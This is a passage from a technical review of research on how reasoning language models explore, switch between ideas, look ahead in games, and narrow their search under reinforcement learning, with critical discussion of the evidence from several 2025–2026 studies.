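The first, *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025), intervenes while the model is writing. A program detects words such as "Alternatively" that signal a switch to a new thought. A process reward model, which is trained to grade steps of reasoning, then scores the thought before the switch. If the score is above 0.7, the program deletes the switch, goes back to the end of the old thought, and inserts a prompt saying that the idea looks promising and deserves more work. The program does this at most three times per problem.

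SmartSwitch raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 79.5% to 86.7% on AIME 2024 and from 63.3% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models gained between 4 and 23 points on the same tests. Choosing which thoughts get the prompt seems to matter, because inserting it at every switch, with the same limit of three, lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%. The same model reached 36.7% with the grader that Zhang and colleagues adopted, but only 21.1% to 24.8% with other graders.

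There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. When Zhang and colleagues moved the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.71, QwQ-32B scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, worse than with no intervention. A change of 0.01 directly affects only the few thoughts whose scores lie between the two thresholds, so a real gain should not disappear at both 0.69 and 0.71. Zhang and colleagues describe their accuracies as averages over 32 responses, but all ten of SmartSwitch's AIME scores equal a whole number of problems out of 30, as they would in a single run. In a single run, QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2024 would be about two problems.

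SteadyThought, from October 2026, trains the model instead. Peng and colleagues collect a model's own solutions to olympiad-level problems and find the switches between thoughts by looking for both switch words and high entropy on either side of a paragraph break. For each thought, they give the model only the question and that thought, and make it continue to an answer while almost entirely preventing it from using words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the answer is right, they treat the thought as promising.

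Each promising thought yields a pair of continuations: *w*, which stays with the thought and succeeds, and *l*, which is what the model originally wrote after switching. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( (*β*/|*w*|) log π(*w*) − (*β*/|*l*|) log π(*l*) − *γ* )

Here π is the model's probability of a continuation given the question and the thought, |*w*| and |*l*| are lengths in tokens, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant *β* scales the differences, and *γ* sets a margin. The loss falls as *w* becomes more likely per token relative to *l*. Dividing by length keeps the comparison from being distorted, because *w* is usually much shorter.

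Making the model finish a thought is a better test of whether the thought was promising than asking a judge. The test is imperfect because the model might have solved the problem from the question alone, without help from the thought.

Average accuracy over the four tests rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points, depending on the model, while token use fell by 19% to 35%. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B rose from 67.1% to 73.8%. The largest gain was in programming, where Qwen3-8B rose from 71.8% to 83.2% even though its training problems were all mathematical. Chains also became shorter on problems the models had solved before training, so part of the drop in token use comes from less overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after a correct answer.

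Training a model to persist with its ideas could make it less likely to abandon wrong ones. To check, Peng and colleagues collected responses whose first thought was wrong, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had models continue from that thought. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 23.5% of the time before training and 26.6% after it. The 1.5B model went from 13.2% to 20.3%. The training therefore did not harm recovery on this test, but both models usually failed to recover even before they were trained to persist.

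### Holding on to bad ideas

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models have trouble recovering from bad starts. It splits reasoning chains at the word "Alternatively" and has the model answer from the first piece alone. When that early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% on questions the model usually failed and still 33% on questions it usually got right.

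Some chains also return to ideas they have already examined. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 typically restates the problem, works out a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in further cycles. Longer cycles tend to try a new way of setting up the problem. Many shorter ones recheck an earlier set-up, which the paper calls rumination.

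One study measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences that repeat earlier text. This share increased with problem difficulty, and there was some evidence that it was higher in wrong answers. The measure is rough because longer texts have more chances to repeat themselves, and a model may need to restate an equation to use it. It also doesn't distinguish useful checks from pointless ones.

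People seem to divide their effort differently from reasoning models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, June 2026) compared human attempts at reasoning problems with those of six open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The main test used 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule and draw the resulting grid. The models tended to produce longer reasoning chains on puzzles that took people longer.

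When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed chains were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The estimated differences were in the same direction for each group on a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations, although the human difference there was small enough to be due to chance.

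The results of a third test, of relational reasoning, were less clear. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer for both people and models. A joint analysis of the problems both groups attempted still found a difference between them, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

The claim that people disengage is also true only on average. Among failed human attempts at the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people gave up early and others worked hard and still failed. The model data are limited in a different way. Each model tried each puzzle once, so we can only compare a model that failed a puzzle with other models that solved it. We can't tell whether the same model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves it.

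A model can also spend a long time on a problem without staying with one approach. A very long failed chain could come from persisting with one bad idea or from running through dozens, and the token count alone would look the same. Wang found that failed chains on the visual puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "actually", which often come with a change of direction, than successful chains of similar length.

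In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (September 2026), Lai, Bao and colleagues offer an account of how reasoning can get stuck. They studied small looped models, including a language model with 140 million parameters, on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles. A looped model repeatedly applies the same computation to an internal state, a long list of numbers, until the answer encoded in that state stops changing. It does not write a chain of thought.

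Lai and colleagues ran the same model on the same puzzle from different starting states. On hard puzzles, tiny changes to the starting state could greatly increase the number of loops needed to reach the same answer. The slow runs had passed close to saddle points, which are states that draw a run in from some directions and push it away in others. When they converted these states into answers, they found near-misses, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze path that ended in a dead end.

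In this study, near-misses mostly delayed success. Lai and colleagues left out cases where fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final solution, so their main results cannot show that near-misses lead to wrong answers. They also followed a small model through training. Early on, runs settled on wrong answers and stayed there. When the model learned to solve the problems, many of those wrong answers became saddle points, which runs approached and then left. Lingering near a wrong answer was therefore a side effect of learning to escape it. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in written chains of thought, because they keep earlier attempts in the text, while a looped model repeatedly overwrites its state.

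### Does switching cause failure?

The original finding, that wrong answers contain far more switches, would appear even if switching did no harm. Suppose a model tries up to ten approaches and stops as soon as one works. On half of its problems, each approach has an even chance of working, and on the other half none ever does. Right answers will then contain about two thoughts on average, and wrong answers will contain ten, or 400% more. Yet switching only helps in this example, because without it the model's success rate on the solvable problems would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

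Difficulty has this kind of effect in real models. Wang, Liu and colleagues found more thoughts per answer at each higher difficulty level of MATH500, and Zhang and colleagues found more very short thoughts on harder questions. A fair test therefore has to compare chains written for the same question.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this with ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 16 chains for each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then converted every chain into a graph of steps and marked the steps on branches that the chain had abandoned. From this the researchers computed

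failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps

If a model abandons 4 of the 16 steps in a chain, the fraction of failed steps is 25%. A step counts as "failed" if the model abandoned the branch it was on, even if the step itself was correct.

Among chains for the same question, those with a higher failed-step fraction were less often correct. This held for all ten models in both subjects, and the fraction predicted errors more consistently than length did. Because the question is the same, its difficulty cannot explain the pattern, but luck still can. A chain that happens to begin with a good idea can reach the answer without abandoning anything, while one that begins with a bad idea has to switch to another to succeed.

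Feng and colleagues therefore also ran two experiments. In the first, they sampled 64 chains per problem and selected the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which improved accuracy by up to 10% on AIME 2025. This shows that the fraction is useful for choosing among finished chains, but not that failed steps cause wrong answers. The second experiment gives better evidence of a cause, because accuracy rose substantially when they deleted the abandoned branches from chains that had ended in wrong answers. Abandoned attempts evidently keep influencing the model because they remain in the text it reads as it writes.

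This result changes how to interpret the link between switching and failure. The deleted branches were ones the model had already left, so the damage came from having failed attempts in its context. A model that switches ten times accumulates ten abandoned attempts, but switching less helps only if the model stays with an approach that works. Forcing it to stay with a first approach that fails would leave one long failed attempt in its context instead.

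The other interventions fit this explanation. Penalising every early switch raised scores by about a point on average in Peng and colleagues' tests, and prompting the model to continue at every switch gave no improvement in Zhang and colleagues'. SteadyThought, which trains models to stay only with thoughts that led to a right answer, did better. So these open-weight models miss some correct answers by dropping good ideas, but most of the extra switching in wrong answers probably comes from hard problems and bad starts.

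### One chain can do both

A model can fail in both ways, by dropping a good idea and then holding on to a worse one. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Seatings that differ only by rotation count as one.

DeepSeek-R1 first treated the three friends as one block. That leaves six units, which can sit around the table in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives the correct answer of 720. The model then fixed Pierre's seat and placed Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, which gave 2 × 5! = 240. This method misses the seatings in which Pierre is at one end of the group, but the model did not correct this error and began to question its first answer. It returned to 240 in its thirteenth cycle, started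 and dropped a new formula in the eighteenth, and arrived at 480 in the twentieth.

In this chain, the model doubted a correct solution, kept returning to a faulty one, and abandoned a new idea after a sentence. A penalty on switching might have protected the first answer, but it could also have kept the model working longer on the faulty method. The model needed to work out why its answers of 720 and 240 differed. One seating with Pierre at the end of the group would have shown that the second method was incomplete.

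## Is the search systematic, and does looking further ahead change the decision?

In the seating problem, DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to a faulty method. An ordinary search program keeps a list of the positions it has examined and the branches it still has to try, so it neither repeats work nor skips any. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue that reasoning models instead wander among possible solutions, repeating some work and skipping some. They argue that this is often good enough on shallow problems but fails on deep ones.

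### Three conditions for a systematic search

Lu and colleagues describe a problem as a set of states, with rules about which state can follow which, a starting state, and one or more goals. In make-24, a state is the numbers that remain, such as 16, 4 and 5 after 9+7. A search is systematic if it meets three conditions:

- Validity: every step obeys the rules. Using the same 4 twice would break this condition.
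- Effectiveness: the search reaches at least one goal.
- Necessity: every state visited helps to reach a goal or to establish a dead end. A state is unnecessary if an editor could cut it, alone or with others, without creating an illegal step or losing a goal or a dead end.

The necessity condition allows failed attempts as long as they are finished. Trying every continuation of 9+7 counts as necessary because it rules out that opening. The chain in the first section that tried three openings fails the condition because it leaves most continuations of 9+7 untried, although it still solves the puzzle in a few lines. Dropping an opening because it looks poor is unsystematic by this definition, even when the judgement is right.

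Lu and colleagues looked for failures on eight tasks with standard solution procedures, including make-24, factorising numbers and counting islands on a grid. They told the models to write each step in a fixed format so a program could compare the steps with correct ones. They found eight kinds of error. In some chains, the model broke the rules, for instance by referring to characters beyond the end of a string. In others, it skipped part of the search, backtracked to the wrong point, or kept using information that an earlier step had made out of date.

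In two of the examples, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be done with 8×(2+13−12). One chain kept retrying 12+13−8+2, which is 19. The other alternated between the same two failed ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Examples like these show that the errors occur, but not how often, and the unfamiliar format may have caused some of the errors.

### How small omissions add up

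The argument about deep problems is mathematical. Suppose a solution lies at the end of a single path through a tree, and at each level the model has a 95% chance of keeping the branch that leads to it. The model's chance of keeping the whole path is about 60% over 10 levels (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% over 50 levels (0.95⁵⁰). A search program that never omits a branch would succeed every time, given enough steps.

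Lu and colleagues' general formula allows for several solutions:

success = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*

Here *q* is the chance of keeping the needed branch at each level, *d* is the depth of the tree and *m* is the number of solutions. The exponent is *d*−1, so a tree of depth 11 gives 10 chances to omit a needed branch. With ten solutions and *q* at 0.95, the probability of success is above 99.9% after 10 chances, 55% after 50 and 6% after 100. A benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions would therefore hide the weakness almost completely.

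The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although paths to different solutions often share early branches. It also assumes that the model never returns to an omitted branch, and that each omission loses the branch it needed. If the model drops one of two branches in 5% of cases, and is equally likely to drop either, it loses the needed one only 2.5% of the time. Its success over 50 levels is then 28% instead of 8%. Success still falls exponentially with the number of levels, but more slowly.

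Omissions also matter less when a model can tell good branches from bad ones. The tree-search program that used GPT-4 kept only five partial solutions at each step and still solved most of its make-24 puzzles. The formula fits best when the right branch can't be identified until the end.

Lu and colleagues asked models to list all the distinct orderings of a set of items, some of which may be identical. This task requires searching every branch. They tested o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. As the number of orderings grew, every model eventually listed a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner.

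This confirms that these models did not enumerate reliably. It is weaker evidence about problems that need only one solution, and length alone can cause some of the decline. The three smallest models were limited to 32,768 tokens, or fewer than seven for each of the 5,040 orderings of seven different items.

### Exploring when the rules are unknown

All the tasks in that study have known rules, so a model could in principle work everything out before answering. Other experiments hide the rules, so the model's situation is more like that of the gambler at the slot machines.

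Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used the video game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine pairs of elements to discover new ones, up to 720 in all. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, or about 1 in 75. The researchers compared five models with records from 29,493 people:

| Player | Average number of elements found in 500 attempts |
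|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 |

According to the paper's abstract, every model except o1 explored less well than people. But the paper's results show that DeepSeek-R1 also beat the human average, so both reasoning models did better than people and the other three models did worse.

Pan and colleagues then asked which of two strategies explained each player's choices. A player can favour elements that it has rarely used, which they score as

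*U* = √( log *T* / (*t* + 1) )

where *T* is the total number of attempts and *t* is the number that used the element. Or a player can favour elements likely to open up many more combinations, a strategy called empowerment. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player who understands the words should try "human" first.

People used both strategies. Most of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made models try more new pairs, but most of those pairs produced nothing, so choosing pairs for novelty alone again worked poorly.

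The "too fast" in the title comes from an analysis of Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity. Features that tracked how little an element had been used were clearest in layer 2, and those that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1. The best match for empowerment came only at layer 72. Pan and colleagues concluded that the model chooses before it has processed empowerment.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model produces its answer only after the last layer, so late features can still influence it. When the researchers switched off the empowerment feature, choices guided by empowerment decreased, which suggests that layer 72 was not too late to affect the choice. The finding also comes from a model that wasn't trained to write long chains of thought.

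Another drawback of Little Alchemy 2 as a test is that players have published its combinations online, so a model might remember some of them. *ExplorationBench* (2026) avoids this with two invented systems whose rules contradict their manuals. In one, a small programming language, the number 100 prints as 127, and a command counts positions from one although the manual says zero. A model has four rounds to write test programs and see what they print. It must then solve 70 new tasks without running any code.

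Claude Opus 5 solved 3.8% of these tasks before its best run of exploration and 89.0% after it, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11.0% to 88.1%. With extra turns to think but no feedback, the ten systems solved between 0.5% and 11.0%, so the gains came from the results of the test programs. Choosing the tests also mattered, since nine of the ten systems did worse when they were given the results of their own best series of tests instead of choosing tests as they went.

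Results varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored only 49.0% in the worst of its three runs, and Kimi K3's three runs ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%. In 6 of the 30 runs on the programming language, the final score was at least three points below an earlier one. Even when models had correctly stated every rule a task required, they solved it only 73.4% of the time.

These results weaken the general claim that reasoning models wander. Later models can explore an unfamiliar system and learn most of what they need, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every run of the grid task. The objection about reliability still stands, because the same model with the same budget may explore well in one run and badly in the next.

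### How far ahead do models look?

A model could examine every option and still judge each one badly because it doesn't consider what happens next. This is easy to study in games because the opponent replies to each move. In the four-in-a-row study by Chen and colleagues, from May 2026, players take turns claiming any empty cell on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models have probably seen far less of it in training than of chess or Go.

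In a tournament among 27 models, every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. The rest of the analysis used 9,696 traces from the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available. The 14 were versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen models, Llama-3.3-70B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at two effort settings. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model considered.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B is the most informative case because the same weights produced larger trees and more wins at the high setting than at the medium setting. The extra tokens may also have helped it read the board correctly, so tree size may not fully explain the additional wins.

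The trees were wide and shallow. Chen and colleagues measured depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across the models, slightly less than the model's own move and one reply. Individual models averaged between 1.00 and 3.48. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated their depth at 4 to 6 plies, with more experienced players looking further ahead.

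The two depths don't measure quite the same thing. Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from text, while the earlier researchers inferred people's trees from their moves. A model might look ahead without writing it down, and a person might choose a move that only looks deeply planned.

Breadth, the number of first moves considered, predicted a model's win rate after controlling for depth (*p* = 0.0025), but depth did not predict it after controlling for breadth (*p* = 0.82). This comparison could easily miss a modest benefit from depth, because there were only 14 entrants and depth and breadth tended to rise together. It does show that the stronger players in this group differed from the weaker ones mainly by considering more first moves.

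### Myopic and full-tree choices

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of the trees helped explain the moves the models played. They scored each position on how central the pieces were and how many unblocked lines of two, three or four each player had. They adjusted the weights in this score to fit each language model's choices, and compared different ways of using the scores.

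Take a small tree in which the model considers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the model:

| Move | Score straight after the move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A myopic player considers only the score right after its own move, so it prefers A. A full-tree player assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, so it values A at −5 and B at 0, and prefers B. For longer sequences of moves, it works back from the end, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

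To allow for inconsistent play, Chen and colleagues converted the values into probabilities:

P(move) = exp(*V*(move)) / Σ exp(*V*)

where *V* is a move's value and the sum covers all the moves considered. The myopic player would choose A about 88% of the time, and the full-tree player less than 1% of the time. Watching which moves a language model plays in many such positions can therefore show which description fits better.

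The myopic description fitted better than the full-tree description for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two predicted the move correctly, the myopic description was right 1,236 times and the full-tree description 512 times. In earlier studies of people playing the game, the full-tree description fitted better.

Chen and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two, with a weight *γ* on the deeper positions. The best weight was close to zero for every model. When they scored positions differently, the best weight was zero for ten models, but 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. So a few models may have used some lookahead.

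The comparison puts the full-tree description at a disadvantage. The 140 hand-transcribed traces contained about 800 first moves but only about 190 replies, so most candidate moves had no replies. The full-tree calculation therefore compared moves scored after the opponent's best answer with moves scored before any answer. Models probably looked ahead most on their leading candidates, and the calculation would then have lowered the scores of those moves.

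A myopic player still takes its opponent into account. The score counts the opponent's unblocked lines, so it can reflect an urgent threat without further lookahead. The models that gave more weight to such threats won more often.

### Deleting the lookahead

The pruning experiment avoids the problem of incomplete trees because it tests the text directly. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph in the traces of three models with the move discussed and the depth of lookahead in plies. Chen and colleagues then deleted selected paragraphs and made each model choose again, with almost no room for new reasoning.

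Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting every paragraph about the chosen move changed it in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move that didn't mention the opponent's replies lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the paragraphs about the replies as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

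A model therefore doesn't need to reread its lookahead to make the same choice, but the lookahead may still have mattered. The experiment restored sentences such as "this move looks strong" because they mention no reply, even if the model had reached that verdict by looking several moves ahead. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to prevent the model from looking ahead and let it write new verdicts.

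GPT-5's errors in extracting the trees are a smaller concern. It found 97% of the first moves that a person had marked and 84% of the moves four plies ahead. It also added some moves that the person hadn't marked, and the totals at each depth were close. It agreed with the person about the deepest ply in 98.6% of traces. The restriction to one game is more serious, because a player may have little reason to look far ahead in four-in-a-row if most threats are visible on the board.

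Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, found deeper trees in another game, Go. They used problems in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones, which involves following a sequence to its end. The deepest line in the trees of Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-VL-235B was typically between four and five and a half levels, or roughly three to four and a half moves, since the final verdict on a line counts as one level.

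The models often pursued the wrong moves. On the easiest Go problems, Kimi-K2.5 was right 52.0% of the time when given four first moves to choose from, but 27.8% when it had to find the move itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.0% to 65.0%. On the hardest problems tested, Kimi-K2.5 fell from 34.0% to 4.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 33.0% to 19.0%. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so part of each drop comes from losing the chance of a lucky guess. KataGo, a specialist Go program, solved 43% of the hardest problems without options while examining only 200 positions for each.

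Bai and colleagues conclude that directing effort towards the right move matters more than the width or depth of the tree. They scored chains on how early the correct move appears and how much of the tree is about it, and this score tracked accuracy more closely than token use did. Some of that relationship is automatic, since a chain that ends with the correct move will usually have a large share of its tree about that move. The drop in accuracy without the four options is better evidence, because it suggests that models often pick the correct move from a list when they would not have proposed it.

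### Recognising ideas they failed to find

*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) tests that possibility on research ideas by adapting the game of Twenty Questions to 200 papers accepted at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The player sees the problem a paper addressed and tries to discover its solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Another model, which has read the full paper, answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". Every ten questions, the player writes down its best guess, and three judge models rate it from 1 to 10. People who compared pairs of guesses agreed with the judges 91.2% of the time about which was closer to the solution.

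The six players were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers left out newer models, whose training data might have included the papers.

Most of the progress came early. The first ten questions raised scores by 1.3 to 3.2 points, and the next twenty by 0.2 to 0.8. Over the remaining seventy, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost nothing, Gemma and Claude improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily. A hundred questions were enough in principle, because a hundred perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, far more than there are ideas for solving any research problem.

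To test how much the early questions mattered, Gao and colleagues took a model's best and worst of three games on each paper, cut both off after 10, 20 or 30 questions, and had the model finish each one three more times. In Gemma's games cut after 30 questions, the better start led by 2.28 points at the cut and by 2.30 after 100 questions. Across the four models tested, the better start stayed ahead on 73% to 79% of papers when 30 questions were kept and on 63% to 68% when only ten were kept. A poor opening was therefore a handicap, but the model could sometimes overcome it.

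The weaker models might have stalled because they didn't know the relevant methods. To check, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B to list 30 possible solutions for each of 100 papers before playing. GPT-5.4 scored 2.54 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B across all 100 papers, and 2.28 points higher on the 24 where both lists contained the right idea. Evidently, a model could list the right idea and still fail to find it in the game.

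### Supplying questions and ideas

Two further experiments separate proposing from choosing. In the first, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each proposed a question in every round, and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the results with GPT-OSS-120B choosing were:

| Source of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B playing alone | 4.16 |
| Four proposals from GPT-OSS-120B, which then chose one | 4.57 |
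| Proposals from all four models, with a random choice | 4.43 |
| Proposals from all four models, with GPT-OSS-120B choosing | 5.20 |

Better proposals helped most when the model could choose among them. It picked GPT-5.4's question 34% of the time and its own 30%, so it wasn't just copying the strongest player. The score was between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever of the four players chose.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is generating good questions rather than judging them. That fits the weaker models, which each gained just over a point, but their judgement was far from perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 points lower with the shared pool than alone, so any model choosing from the pool could probably have done better by always taking GPT-5.4's question.

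Choosing can also be the weak point in other settings. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) describes a search task in which the options are provided and the model only has to balance exploration and exploitation in selecting among them. The language models tested did worse than established search algorithms.

In the second experiment, the player received a survey of 20 to 42 possible approaches to the problem before the game. One version of the survey named the paper's core idea, and another replaced it with a real technique from the same family that the paper did not use. In a paper on generating ring-shaped molecules, for example, the core idea was to guide the process with persistent homology, a mathematical description of shape. The player was not told whether the survey contained the answer, and had no access to the survey when it wrote its guesses.

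Naming the core idea raised the final score by 1.25 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.08 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.60 for Qwen3.6, 0.36 for Gemma and 0.16 for GPT-5.4. Models that scored lower without this help generally gained more from it.

The players asked about the real idea in 67% to 89% of games, usually within the first six questions, but about the decoy in only 29% to 52%. Both phrases occupied the same place in the survey, so this difference is good evidence that the players recognized the real idea rather than reaching it by working down the list. The gain in score is weaker evidence, because part of it came from the answering model, which confirmed the right idea once the player had asked about it.

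### Too few branches and too many

To see how the games unfolded, Gao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra arrange each game's questions as a tree. It placed each follow-up question beneath the one it followed and started a new main branch for each question that opened a new direction.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 over-exploited. They opened only 5.2 to 5.5 main branches per game and seldom left one, even after a "no". In one game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned that a paper compressed a network using statistics of its weights, then spent dozens of questions guessing which statistic without ever asking whether the main idea was something else.

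GPT-OSS-120B over-explored. It opened 13.7 main branches and switched branches about 30% of the time, whether the last answer was "yes" or "no". GPT-5.4, Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened between 7.2 and 8.2 main branches and were more likely to follow up a question after a "yes" than after a "no". GPT-5.4, for example, followed up 39% of the time after a "yes" and 24% after a "no".

Across all 1,200 games, after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and between papers, final scores were highest at about eight main branches and lower on either side. This does not show that aiming for eight branches would improve scores, because Gao and colleagues did not make any model open more or fewer branches. A player whose every idea gets a "no" will tend to open more branches because it is losing.

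## Does reinforcement learning narrow the search?

Some of the models in Gao and colleagues' guessing game opened only a few branches, perhaps partly because of their training. RLVR can reward only answers the model has sampled, so it tends to strengthen approaches that were already common. Researchers have counted the solutions that disappear as a result in small models trained on number puzzles. They disagree more about whether training also shrinks the set of problems a model can solve.

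### Why common successes become more common

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to each question, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead compares each reward with a prediction from a second network.

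Zhou and Li give a simplified formula for how such updates affect a model's choice of opening:

push = *q* × (*s* − *m*)

Here *q* is how often the model chooses the opening, *s* is how often it succeeds after choosing it, and *m* is its average success rate over all openings. The update adds a multiple of the push to the opening's logit, or raw score.

Suppose a model chooses among three openings for the make-24 puzzle with 4, 5, 7 and 9, and succeeds 40% of the time overall. If one update adds ten times the push to each logit, the result is:

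| Opening | Chosen before | Success rate | Push | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×7 | 70% | 50% | +0.07 | 87.6% |
| 4×9 | 10% | 50% | +0.01 | 6.9% |
| 9+7 | 20% | 0% | −0.08 | 5.6% |

Training makes the model choose 9+7 less often, as it should. But 4×9 also becomes rarer, even though it works as often as 4×7 and training raises its logit too. The model chose 4×7 seven times as often as 4×9, so the logit of 4×7 rises seven times as much, and the two openings compete for the same probability. The gap between them keeps widening until almost no attempts fail.

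Chance makes this worse, because the model learns from only a few samples. If it draws eight answers per puzzle, an opening that it chooses 70% of the time and completes correctly half the time has a 97% probability of producing at least one success. If the model chooses that opening only 1% of the time, the probability falls to 4%. If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that puzzle under GRPO.

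### What drives entropy down

As probability concentrates on fewer continuations, the model's average token entropy usually falls, sometimes almost to zero. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under many settings to find the cause of this entropy collapse. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, they trace it mainly to tokens in answers that scored above average. A model mostly samples tokens that were already likely, so rewarding them makes them even more likely.

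Whether the search narrows depends partly on clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move while the model learns from one batch of samples. By default, the update stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token at 60% can then reach 72%, but one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit to 28%, entropy no longer collapsed and even increased. Allowing larger decreases produced the most severe collapse of any clipping setting they tried, because rare tokens could become even rarer.

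That result can be consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that variety increases when training makes failed attempts less likely, because the effect depends on which tokens become less likely. Lowering the probability of a dominant token makes the alternatives more likely, while lowering the probability of a rare token removes an alternative.

Reusing the same batch for more updates also sped up the collapse in entropy. It improved scores on the training problems, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose by less than 1%, and pass@64 fell. Training on less varied problems also lowered entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

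Entropy collapse also made the model overconfident. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually gave its correct answers higher probability than its wrong ones. GRPO raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap. Accuracy could improve without these changes. When an added term kept entropy near its starting level, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 continued to improve and ended higher than without the term.

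### Base models catch up with more attempts

Lower entropy does not necessarily mean that a model solves fewer problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this more directly by comparing models' pass@k before and after RLVR, with *k* as high as 1,024. They used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, and also tested models on programming and questions about images.

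The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128.

A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves the first and never solves the second. Accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. But with 50 attempts, the base model has a 99.5% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only one.

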